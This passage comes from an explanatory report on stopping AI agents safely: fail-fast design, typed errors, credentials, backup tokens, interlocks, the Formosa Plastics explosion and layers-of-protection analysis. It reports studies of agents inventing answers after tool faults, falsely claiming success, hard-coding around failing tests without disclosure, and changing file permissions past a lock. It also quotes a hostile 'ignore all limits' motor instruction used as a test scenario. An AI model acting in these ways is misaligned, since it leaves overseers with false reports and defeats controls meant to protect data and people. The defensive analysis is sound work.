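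A rehearsal caused one of the losses described earlier, when an agent gave Prisma the live database's address instead of the scratch copy's. The target check should therefore cover the rehearsal server too, and the rehearsal password should not work on the live server.

Other facts emerge only after the step. In March, an auditor may ask for the addresses exactly as customers typed them, a need that nobody would have thought to test for in January. If the shop kept the old column longer, more of these needs would emerge while the data still existed. But the shop would have to maintain the column for that extra time, and privacy law may limit how long it can keep data it no longer needs.

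Waiting can also cause a loss. Suppose a further check would take 30 minutes and has a 2% chance of catching a fault costing $50,000. The check is worth 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000 on average. If the delay costs the shop $20 a minute, the check costs $600 and is worth running. At $50 a minute it costs $1,500, and the shop should go ahead without it. If somebody is using a stolen password to copy customers' addresses, each minute may cost far more, and the agent should permanently cancel the password before doing anything else.

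## Making failures visible and making them stop the work

Putting checks before irreversible steps doesn't help if the agent carries on after a check fails, as the PocketOS agent did after its failed login. The failure has to stop the work, and someone who can act has to hear about it.

### Fail-fast design

Engineers call a component *fail-fast* if it either works correctly or detects its own fault, signals the failure and stops. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) credits the idea to Schlichting and explains how Tandem, a computer maker, used it in machines built to survive faults. Each program checks its inputs, intermediate results, outputs and data structures. It shares data with other programs only by sending messages, so when it stops, the damage stays inside it.

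Stopping early limits how far an error can spread. Suppose the online shop's agent is copying 60,000 addresses into a new table, and after row 10,000 its code starts swapping the street and the town. If a program compares each batch of 500 with the originals and stops the copying at the first mismatch, only 500 rows are wrong. If it compares them only at the end, 50,000 rows are wrong, and other programs may already have printed labels from them.

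In an interview with ACM Queue, a database engineer warned that continuing without understanding what has gone wrong can be very dangerous, and advised stopping and recovering from redundant copies. Tandem's machines had a spare module that took over within seconds, so stopping caused little disruption. An agent rarely has a useful spare, because a second copy of the same model may make the same mistake. A person usually has to take over, which makes each stop more disruptive.

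### How agents turn loud failures into silent ones

An ordinary program often crashes when a file it needs is missing. An agent can look for the data elsewhere, which is part of what makes it useful, but it can also write an answer without the data.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, planted faults in the tools of four agents, which ran on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents worked on 30 small tasks with real files and databases, and an AI judge compared each final answer with the correct one. Over 2,100 runs, the agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact 17.3% of the time, from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for the smaller Llama. The kind of fault mattered more than the model:

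| What the tool returned | Correct answer | Invented or wrong answer | Admitted failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data, with no error | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| A timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. The 38.3% figure probably understates this danger, because the fault left the tool's output unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred.

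In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) distinguished failures that a tool reports from failures it does not. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 questions, such as what an account's balance was, and gave it a simulated tool that never returned a usable value. When the tool's status was "error", the model never answered dishonestly. When the status was "ok", it answered dishonestly about 19% of the time on average, and 45.3% of the time when the tool had replaced the value with the word "redacted". Some of these answers repeated the unusable text as if it were the balance, which a reader might notice.

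Agents also report success without checking. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 recorded runs by eight model families on simulated customer service tasks. In a typical case, an agent told an airline customer that a $686 refund had gone through when the database had no record of it. False reports of success made up 45% of the failures on airline tasks and 48% on retail tasks, or about 10% of all runs in each. On telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, they made up 3% of failures. Letting a second party check the result may therefore greatly reduce false reports, but the telecoms tasks also differed in other ways.

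Those runs used models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and newer ones seem to do better. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing Anthropic's own tests, puts the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work at 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic also says the later Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to falsely claim to have finished a task.

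Newer models still sometimes make a test pass without solving the problem. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave three Claude models programming tasks whose visible tests no correct solution can pass. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%, in each case by writing code that treated the faulty test as a special case. In 16 of the study's 55 cases, the agent wrote the special case before running any test, so repeated failure does not seem to explain the behavior. The rates would be lower on ordinary tasks, where correct solutions can pass the tests.

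When Ghosh asked for a final report, the agents disclosed the special case in all 55 cases. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus disclosed it in none of 52 cases and mostly wrote no text at all. Requiring a report is an easy way to make this kind of failure more visible, as long as somebody reads it.

Errors can also disappear in the software around the model. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs. In one, a malformed character made a request fail, and a logging function wrote the error message into the stream that carried data to the next step. The model at that step turned the message into a confident analysis of a "crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The most important repair was to send log messages to a separate stream.

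In another case, a backup AI provider's free quota had run out. The provider's reply gave the reason, but each program that relayed it dropped some of the detail, and the operator received only "502: Bad Gateway".

Coding agents may create more such gaps. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Moran, 2026) examined 4,882 sets of code changes that five coding agents submitted. Tests covered error-handling code the least, missing up to 86% of it in Java and 81% in Python. An untested handler may discard an error instead of passing it on.

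### Errors that say what went wrong

A *typed error* is a refusal in a fixed format that states what the system refused, why, and whether trying again could help. Ye and Dang (2026), in *SilentProbe*, show what happens without one. They sent four requests to a commercial search service, which answered each with the code for success:

| Seniority filter | Company size filter | Results |
|---|---|---|
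| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | None | 160,884 |

The service expects "vp", and a comma between the two ends of a size range. When it received a hyphen instead, it returned the same result as with no size filter. An agent that wrote "vice_president" could reasonably report that nobody matched. With typed errors, the service would reject the request, name the unknown value and list the permitted ones.

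The agent also needs an acceptable way to report failure. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents still gave wrong answers 70.1% of the time after a warning that a tool's result had failed a check. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut this to 18.2%. Sethi and colleagues required the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before each answer, and the overall rate of dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Their tool always failed, so the test could not show whether the model would also write "FAILED" when the tool had worked.

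A general instruction to be honest had less effect. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, it lowered the rate of invented answers from 17.3% to 13.7%, but it did not help with truncated data, because an agent cannot report missing data it has not noticed.

### Checking the result instead of the report

When the shop's agent reports that it has copied 60,000 addresses, a separate program should count the rows in the new table and compare them with the originals. That check, rather than the agent's report, should determine whether the next step starts.

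The comparison needs a source unaffected by the fault. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that compared the figures in an agent's answer with what its tools had returned, and used a stronger model to correct the agent as it worked. Invented answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% when the tool had returned partial data. If a tool returns only half the rows, a total of those rows still matches the tool's output, so the comparison can't reveal that the rest are missing.

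Asking another AI model to judge the record is an uncertain substitute. Advani tested five models as judges of whether customer service agents had succeeded, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ghosh's judge, the newer Sonnet 5.5, caught all 55 special cases, while fixed rules caught 27. Its task was probably easier, since the code contained the special case and the agents' final reports admitted it. A database query can show whether a refund reached the customer's card, which a transcript may not.

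### Stops that need a reset from outside

After a boiler loses its flame, the controls keep the fuel off until an operator has found the cause. The shop could do the same by setting its database server to cancel the agent's password whenever the server refuses a bulk deletion. Only an engineer could issue a new password, so the agent could not respond to the refusal by trying a different command.

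Claude Code has something close to a boiler's lockout. In its *auto mode*, an automated check replaces most approval prompts and blocks risky actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the program returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This is weaker than a lockout because the user can let the work continue with a click, without finding out what went wrong.

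An interlock can also stop an agent when it repeats itself. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) describe an agent that calculated a company's average profit correctly and then repeated the calculation until it ran out of turns. They propose forcibly ending such runs. Their evidence comes from four tasks and seven older models, and they have not tried the forced stop on a running agent.

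Some errors justify a retry before the work stops. Gray conjectured that most faults in mature software are temporary and disappear when the program tries again. A sensible rule would allow one or two retries after a timeout, but none after a refusal that protects valuable data.

### Planting faults to see whether the agent halts

A company can test this by revoking an agent's access to a practice database halfway through a job. The test should record whether the agent changes anything afterwards and whether an alert reaches the right person.

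Common measures of reliability reward agents for finishing a task despite a fault. Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's success rate with planted faults by its success rate without them, so an agent that stops and asks for help scores lower. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' tests, the planted fault was a file the agent had no permission to read. When the researchers let agents change file permissions, DeepSeek-V4's correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. The researchers count this as recovery, which is fair for an accidental fault. But if somebody had locked the file on purpose, changing its permissions would have defeated an interlock.

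The checks themselves also need to be tested with planted faults. Wu deliberately broke the rules that the assistant's automatic checks enforced, to see whether each check would report the violation. One didn't, and the investigation found 67 checks that had been running empty code, and passing, for months.

### Who hears the failure

Even an accurate alarm can go to the wrong place. The gateway that carried the assistant's messages once failed for nine hours, and three alarms failed to alert anyone. A quiet-hours filter silenced both message channels, including the one for emergencies. A monitor only wrote its warning to a log, and a restart program reported success without checking that the gateway worked. Wu concluded that an alert must travel by a route that the failing system cannot take down.

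Sending alerts to the agent can also cause problems. The assistant's software once stored a system alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model treated the alert as an unfinished task and told the user to change a security setting on the computer.

In Wu's cases, a person reading the assistant's output as a user discovered about 70% of the failures, while more than 4,000 automated tests kept passing. This share is partly a selection effect, because failures that the tests caught never became cases. The system's operator also classified the cases with an AI's help, without an independent check. Still, reading a sample of an agent's finished work takes little effort and can expose failures that nobody thought to write a test for.

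### Why more alarms can mean less protection

An agent should not ask about everything, because too many questions can overwhelm the person answering them. Operators in chemical plants have had this problem with alarms. In an *alarm flood*, alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. Engineers often set the limit at ten alarms in ten minutes. A single fault can cause a flood. For example, a stopped pump can also set off alarms for flow, pressure and level further along. HSE found that two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales.

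Approval prompts wear people down more slowly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue", when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* earlier quoted the company's figure as 93%. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most commands are harmless.

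Anthropic's experiment is more informative. The company paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than real developers because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to promote an alternative to prompts. Still, the decline within sessions is consistent with fatigue.

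These rates show how extra prompts can reduce protection. Suppose an agent attempts five dangerous commands in a long day. If it asks about every command and the user catches 5% of the dangerous ones, the user stops 0.25 of them on average. If it asks only about the few commands it rates riskiest, and those include four of the five dangerous ones, a fresher user who catches 17% stops 0.68 on average, even though one dangerous command runs without a prompt. Asking about fewer commands stops more dangerous ones on average as long as the prompts cover more than 5/17, or about 30%, of them.

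Even the fresher user misses about five in six, so a prompt is a weak permissive. A company should not use one as its main protection for a database it cannot restore.

### Stopping only where it matters

Frequent stops also remove much of the reason for having an agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users cannot start a large task and walk away if they must approve every file change and command. Many users avoid the prompts. In Anthropic's August figures, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. If people routinely disable a strict rule, it may protect less than a milder one they leave on.

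Plants rank alarms by what will happen if nobody acts. A common guideline gives top priority to only about 5% of them, so that a serious alarm stands out. An agent doing the same would log small problems, group related ones into a daily summary, and interrupt somebody only before a step that would be hard to reverse. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* works roughly this way. They use auto mode for coding but personally review each of the agent's comments when its work touches other teams.

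People seem to review larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections may be matters of taste, so the figure does not show that users would catch a dangerous plan.

Ranking reduces interruptions only if few actions rank highly. Waghmare and Sufi's five classes did not reduce the number of prompts because their policy still required a prompt for everything from R2 up. A company could let an automated check handle actions in the middle of the scale. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Because it missed the rest, the most destructive steps also need a firm block.

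Small failures can add up even when none is serious enough to stop the job. The shop could count them and halt the job after, say, 20. Apart from any stops, its engineer would see only two prompts during the migration, one with the planned changes and one before the agent deletes the old column. The second could show the server's name, the number of rows and the date of the last backup that somebody had successfully restored.

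## Enforcing the order outside the model and controlling bypasses

The shop's migration plan puts a tested backup before the deletion. To enforce that order, the shop needs controls on machines the agent cannot change, and it has to decide who may switch those controls off.

### Why a written instruction is not an interlock

Chemical engineers do not count a written procedure as an independent layer of protection. A procedure helps people act correctly, but it depends on the same people whose mistakes it is meant to prevent. An instruction in an agent's prompt has the same weakness. If the model mistakes the live database for the test one, a rule against deleting live data won't stop it, because the model has no reason to think the rule applies. An interlock on the live server blocks the deletion regardless of which database the model thinks it is using.

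*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules in prompts "Pretty Please" requests. They can guide a model's plan, but companies should not rely on them where a firm mechanism is available, such as a program that counts the rows in a deletion. Some policies have no such mechanism because applying them takes judgement, such as deciding whether a reply flatters a customer too much.

Instructions have some effect. In *AIRGuard* (2026), a written policy reduced the success rate of attacks on an agent from 22% to 17%. A program that inspected each tool call before it ran reduced the rate to 4%. The program also lowered the measure of useful work from 86% to 75%, while the written policy did not lower it. These tests involved hostile instructions, so the figures may not apply to honest mistakes.

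The effect of an instruction also depends on the model. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested whether models act on forged claims of authority. In 25 of 509 logged cases where a model carried out the action, it also called the claim forged in the same response. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, held back after detecting a forgery. A company that relies on instructions therefore has to retest them whenever it changes models.

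### Separate credentials for test and live systems

The simplest control is to give the agent a password that works only on the test database. The live server checks each account before running its commands, so it will refuse the connection if the agent uses the wrong address.

This control fails if the agent can reach another password, as at PocketOS, or if its own password allows too much. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other security agencies, gives an invented example of the second failure. A company lets an agent write to every file on its computers so that the agent can install updates. An insider asks the agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both because its permissions allow it.

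The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and credentials that expire when the job ends. The server should check permissions at every request, because an approval granted at start-up may be out of date. Google describes a set-up in which each agent also has its own signing key for requests such as refunds. The key never leaves tamper-resistant hardware, so nobody can leave a copy in a file. The agent can still use the hardware to sign a mistaken refund, so the signature proves who sent the request but not that the refund is right.

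The main drawback is the administrative work. The shop might need separate accounts for reading live data, changing test data, running the migration and deleting the old column. An agent that lacks a permission will stop halfway through a job, and staff who tire of this may give it broad access to save time.

### A token that depends on a tested backup

The shop can also make its live server refuse to delete the address column without a *permissive token*, a short message that proves a good backup exists:

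1. The agent asks a separate backup program for a token.
2. The program copies the live database, restores the copy on another server and compares the two.
3. If they match, the program writes a message with the server's name, the column, the number of rows and an expiry time 30 minutes away.
4. The program signs the message with a secret key that only it and the live server hold.
5. The live server checks the signature, the expiry time and whether anyone has used the token before. It runs the deletion only if the command matches the message.

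One standard kind of signature is an HMAC, a code calculated from the key and the message:

tag = HMAC(key, message).

The live server repeats the calculation and compares the results. If the agent changes the column's name, the tag no longer matches, and the agent cannot calculate a new one without the key. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* combines HMACs with tokens that each permit a particular action.

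The token proves that a backup exists, but not that the deletion is wise. The backup also becomes outdated, so if the shop takes 40 orders an hour, deleting its order table 30 minutes after the backup would lose about 20 orders. The control fails completely if the agent can edit the backup program or read its key.

Each token requires up to an hour of backup and testing, and the shop has to maintain the program. If the program breaks, nobody can delete the column until somebody fixes it, which is usually safer than a failure that allows the deletion.

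### Delayed deletion

With delayed deletion, the server hides the data immediately but erases it later. Any program that needs the data fails while an engineer can still restore it. Railway's two-day delay works this way.

The delay checks nothing, so it helps only if somebody notices in time. Suppose people discover a missing table after *m* hours on average, and are equally likely to discover it in any hour. The chance that nobody has noticed after *d* hours is about

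e^(−d/m).

With a 48-hour delay, a missing order table has a 0.03% chance of going unnoticed if people take 6 hours on average to discover it. For an archive whose loss people take 30 days on average to discover, the chance is 94%. The shop would need to hold the archive for about 90 days to reduce that chance to 5%.

People may not look at a log until something has gone wrong, so a fixed delay before deletion protects logs poorly. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

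The delay needs to cover every way of deleting data, including the API that Railway's delay originally did not cover. It does not help if an agent overwrites every address with a blank, because the server does not treat that as a deletion. Delaying deletion also takes extra storage and risks keeping personal data longer than the law allows.

### Backups the agent cannot write to

Backups are safest when the agent cannot change them. The shop can have its backup server fetch copies from the live server, so neither the live server nor the agent needs a password for the backups. The backup server can also check each copy's age and block changes or deletion before a set date.

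Such a server protects bad data as well as good, so the shop may need older copies too. Adding 12 monthly copies to 30 nightly ones would extend the record from a month to a year and use about 40% more storage. Anyone who can shorten the retention period can defeat the protection, so the agent must not have that permission either.

Logs need similar protection, because an agent that can edit its own log could erase the evidence of a mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends running agents in environments where they have no write access to logs.

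### Limits on spending and volume

A *policy engine* is a program that intercepts each tool call and applies fixed rules to it. *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* (Willison, 2025) quotes an example from Google in which the engine blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz and Olive, 2025) describes the framework as aspirational, so the example does not show how Google's products behave.

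Even with a limit on single purchases, an agent could make 20 purchases of $99 and spend $1,980 without triggering a prompt, so the engine also needs a daily cap. A limit on deletions should count rows instead of commands, since one command can delete an entire database. If the limit is 50 rows a minute and an engineer takes 20 minutes to respond, the agent can delete at most 1,000 rows in that time. This limit does not prevent the loss of a single irreplaceable row.

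Limits also slow legitimate work. At 50 customers a minute, the shop's migration would take 20 hours. An engineer would probably raise the limit for the job, which is a kind of bypass.

Requests for approval need a limit too. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) used simulations and real models to study attacks that flood a reviewer with requests. A fixed cap on requests limited the harm. Human review helped only when a fixed check had already screened the actions.

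### APEXA: five checks on motors

A synchrotron accelerates electrons to produce intense X-rays, and scientists use motors to position samples and detectors in the beam. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *APEXA*, describe an agent that analyses data at a US synchrotron, the Advanced Photon Source, and can also move motors. Before sending a motor command, the server that controls the motors runs five checks:

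- The target position is within the motor's permitted range.
- No limit switch, a sensor at the end of the motor's travel, blocks the move.
- The move covers no more than half of the motor's travel.
- The speed is within its limits.
- A jog, or continuous movement, does not last too long.

Tripathi and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios in which the agent should refuse to move a motor. In one, the agent received a hostile instruction to ignore all limits and move to position 999. They ran each scenario with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the five checks, no unsafe command went through in 200 trials. With only a written safety prompt of about 700 tokens, 15 unsafe commands went through, including at least one from each model. Nine of the 15 were very large moves, and four had targets outside the permitted range.

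The comparison shows that the prompt did not reliably enforce these rules. The score of zero is less informative, because fixed code gives the same answer whichever model sends the command; Tripathi and colleagues say that the result holds "by construction". Refusal was also the right answer in every scenario, so a server that refused all commands would have scored zero too. The trials therefore do not show how often the checks block useful moves.

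The motors were simulated, so the trials could not reveal a jammed limit switch or a wrongly entered range. The checks also do not cover every danger, since two motors could each make a permitted move and still push their equipment into each other. The checks work only if the agent has no other way to send commands to the motors.

APEXA applies the same approach to results. Models sometimes reported a detailed comparison of two calibrations when no command had run, partly because the service connecting the model to its tools could silently drop a request. APEXA now withholds an answer if the model has written a tool call but no tool has run. It makes the model try again and eventually reports that nothing ran. This check cannot detect an incorrect result from a tool that did run.

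Fixed checks can also improve an agent's work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small checks on a tool's inputs and the state of a database could raise task success by preventing hidden errors.

Someone still has to write the rules correctly, and AI models are not yet reliable at this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark in which models translated ordinary language into a formal planning language. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning.

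### Official guidance for plants

*Operational technology* is the equipment and software that control physical processes, such as pumps and power stations. The main official guidance on AI in this field is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries published in December 2025. It advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can invent data and may not be reliable enough. APEXA is consistent with this advice because fixed code decides whether a move is safe.

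The agencies prefer that plants send data out to an AI system without giving it a permanent connection back in. An agent could then recommend closing a valve but could not close it. Where AI controls equipment, they recommend keeping a person involved, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. They also want a fallback to ordinary automation or manual control. Manual control helps only if operators still know how to run the plant, and CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI may erode that skill.

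This guidance is voluntary. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance is broader and stricter, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also advises them to prioritise reversibility over efficiency until security practices mature.

### The explosion at Formosa Plastics

An interlock can work as intended and still fail to prevent a disaster if people can easily bypass it. This happened on 23 April 2004 at Formosa Plastics in Illiopolis, Illinois, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007).

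The plant made PVC plastic by heating vinyl chloride, a highly flammable chemical, under pressure in reactors. After each batch, an operator washed the empty reactor and drained the water through a valve at the bottom. Opening that valve on a running reactor would release vinyl chloride into the building. An interlock therefore kept the valve closed whenever the pressure was above 10 psi (pounds per square inch).

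The plant's previous owner, Borden Chemical, had also added a bypass. If a reaction got out of control, operators could connect the reactor to an empty one to lower the pressure. They had to open the bottom valve to do this, but the interlock kept it shut at high pressure. Borden therefore provided an emergency air hose that could open the valve directly. The rules required a supervisor's permission to use the hose, but anyone could connect it.

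At about 10:30 that night, an operator was cleaning reactor D306. Reactor D310, in the same position in another group of four, was running at about 70 psi. The operator probably went downstairs to drain D306 and walked to D310 by mistake. When the valve would not open, the operator probably thought it was faulty and used the emergency hose. The operator died, so investigators inferred this from the position of the valves and hoses and from interviews with survivors.

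About 15,000 pounds of vinyl chloride escaped. The operator had told nobody about the bypass, so workers upstairs probably assumed equipment had failed. They stayed for up to five minutes trying to relieve the pressure, and then the vapour exploded. Five people died and three were seriously injured. The plant had not reopened when the Board published its report three years later.

The reactors and control panels had clear labels, and lamps showed whether the valves were open. But nothing on the lower level showed whether a reactor was running. Workers there did not normally carry radios, so the operator would have had to climb the stairs to find out. Formosa had also removed the group leaders who used to help with such problems, leaving one shift supervisor for the whole plant.

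The owners had missed several warnings:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | A safety review recommended that a supervisor watch every bypass and that the hose system require a supervisor's key | Borden never made the changes |
| 1999 | Another review recognized that draining a running reactor could be disastrous | Borden accepted the interlock, training and written procedures as enough |
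| June 2003 | An operator at Formosa's plant in Baton Rouge opened the wrong reactor, releasing about 8,000 pounds of vinyl chloride | Managers at Illiopolis did nothing, because the other plant had no such interlock |
| February 2004 | An operator at Illiopolis used the hose without permission and emptied a running reactor into another tank | Formosa retrained operators and set a deadline of 1 April for a new bypass design |

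Staff met several times about the new design but could not agree on one. The explosion came 22 days after the deadline.

Blocking an action without explaining why encourages workarounds. A locked valve looks much like a broken one, so the operator could reasonably have tried to fix it. A display beside the valve reading "D310 running, 70 psi" might have revealed the mistake, but the Baton Rouge operator opened the wrong reactor even though it was labeled and its stirrer was audible.

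Agents also sometimes look for another route when a control blocks them. In a single study of simulated tasks reviewed by Dantas and colleagues, controls blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The reviewers rate the certainty of most of their main findings as very low. The shop's server should at least refuse with a typed error that names somebody who can help. It should send the same message to an engineer, because the agent may ignore it.

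### Rules for bypasses

Banning every bypass would not be safe either. Borden's hose had a real purpose, and the shop may one day need to delete a file of customer data at once because it has appeared on a public website. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommends controls on bypasses that translate into five rules:

| Rule | At Illiopolis | At the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Physical control | Anyone could connect the hose | The bypass needs a hardware key that an engineer keeps in a safe |
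| Visible status | Nothing in the control system showed that the bypass was in use | Every engineer's screen shows a warning until the bypass ends |
| Time limit | The procedure set none | The bypass ends automatically after 30 minutes |
| Second person | A supervisor had to give permission but did not have to watch | A second engineer checks the server's name and the number of rows |
| Record | People could use the hose without leaving a trace | The server logs each use where neither the agent nor the two engineers can edit it |

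A time limit matters because people forget to turn the interlock back on. If the shop uses its bypass twice a month for 30 minutes each time, the interlock is off for about 0.1% of the month. If somebody leaves the bypass on for a week, that rises to 23%. After the explosion, Formosa's other plants required a manager's signature for each bypass, other safeguards while the bypass was active, and a new review every 24 hours.

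The second person has to check independently. Formosa's plant in Delaware City put two locks on each reactor's bottom valve and gave the keys to two operators. In May 2005 the control room operator handed over the second key without leaving the control room, as the rules required. The cleaning operator then went to the wrong reactor, opened both locks and released about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride. A second engineer at the shop who approves a deletion based on the first engineer's description would make the same mistake.

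A record helps only if somebody acts on it. Formosa knew about the misuse in February but left the hose within everyone's reach while staff debated a better design. If the shop finds an unexplained use of its bypass, it should lock the bypass that day, even if choosing a permanent replacement takes months.

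## Layers of protection analysis: the calculation and its record

Many companies use *layers of protection analysis* (LOPA), a simple calculation of how often an accident will still happen with the protection in place, to decide whether a hazard has enough protection. An analyst using it would have given Formosa's interlock little or no credit, because the operator who made the mistake could also bypass the interlock.

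Several chemical companies developed the method in the 1990s, and a 2001 AIChE book gave it common rules. According to *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), engineers have probably carried out several million analyses. Bridges and Dowell, the 2001 book's principal authors, recall that some companies wanted a defence against early standards that would have required automatic shutdown systems even where other protection was adequate.

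### From a cause to a yearly frequency

An analysis begins with one cause and one consequence, such as a stuck level gauge that leads to an explosion at a fuel depot. The analyst then works through five steps:

1. Estimate the *initiating event frequency*, the number of times a year the cause occurs.
2. Multiply it by the probability of any *enabling condition*, which must hold for the cause to matter. A stuck gauge, for example, can make a tank overflow only while somebody is filling it.
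3. Multiply by the PFD of each independent protection layer.
4. Multiply by the *conditional modifiers*. These are the probabilities that circumstances unconnected with the protection allow the harm, such as the chance that escaped vapour ignites or that somebody is nearby.
5. Repeat this for every other cause of the same consequence, add the results and compare the total with a tolerable frequency.

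For one cause, the calculation is

f = f₀ × E × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × M₁ × M₂ × …

where f₀ is the initiating event frequency, E is the probability of the enabling condition and each M is a conditional modifier. HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) gives the full version, which sums this over all causes.

Some engineers call conditional modifiers "lucky factors" (Beedle, 2020, *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA*). If nobody is near a burning tank, nobody dies, but the tank still burns. Each modifier must also assume that the earlier ones turned out badly, so a small workforce may justify a low chance that somebody is nearby, but not also a low chance that a person who is nearby dies.

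HSE expects a company to consider further protection if anyone's total risk of death from a site exceeds one in a million per year. That figure covers all the site's hazards, so a company cannot simply use it as the tolerable frequency for one tank. If ten tanks each just met it, a worker within reach of all ten could face a risk of ten in a million per year from overfilling alone.

### What counts as a protection layer

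HSE sets three tests for a layer:

- It is effective if it detects the danger, determines what to do and acts in time, without help from another layer.
- It is independent if it shares nothing with the initiating event or with any other layer that could make them fail together.
- It is auditable if people can test it, check that it has not deteriorated and keep records of the results.

A spare level sensor with an alarm is not effective if no device or person stops the flow when the alarm sounds. An alarm is not independent if it takes its reading from the gauge whose failure caused the overflow. An operator's habit of glancing at the tanks is not auditable, because no procedure requires it and nobody records it.

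A layer also includes anything that could disable it. Bridges and colleagues give the example of a pressure relief valve, which often has a second valve beside it so that workers can isolate it for maintenance. Several companies found that their relief valves failed on 0.1% to 2% of demands, while the isolating valve was wrongly closed 1% to 4% of the time, despite a tag marking it as sealed open. An analyst who looked up only the relief valve's failure rate might miss the larger part of the risk.

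Bridges and colleagues allow credit for each work group, such as a shift of operators, only once per scenario. Purdue University lists similar rules and excludes training and preventive maintenance. Like written procedures, these only help other layers work.

### Safety integrity levels and limits on credit

If the calculated frequency is too high, the company can add an automatic protective system. The international standard IEC 61511 grades such systems by *safety integrity level* (SIL):

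| Level | PFD | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 demands |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 demands |

An ordinary control system, which runs the plant from day to day, gets much less credit. As a protection layer, it can have a PFD of 0.1 at best. If its failure is the initiating event, the analyst must assume at least 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 11 years. HSE applies this limit even where a site's own records look better, because staff may change ordinary control software without the checks that the standard requires. Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* adds that the standard limits how often one scenario can count the control system.

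A person's response to an alarm has a similar limit. The operator must notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out before the process passes the point of no return. HSE allows a PFD no lower than 0.1 for the whole layer, unless the company designs and assesses the layer under the standard. Even then, HSE rules out SIL 2 or higher for any layer that depends on a person.

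The equipment uses up part of that allowance. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* calculates that the hardware of an ordinary control system contributes 0.045 to the total. The operator could then fail only about one time in 18 without pushing the total above 0.1. The testers in Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts let through 86% of dangerous commands, far too many to earn this credit.

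### A worked example: an overfilled petrol tank

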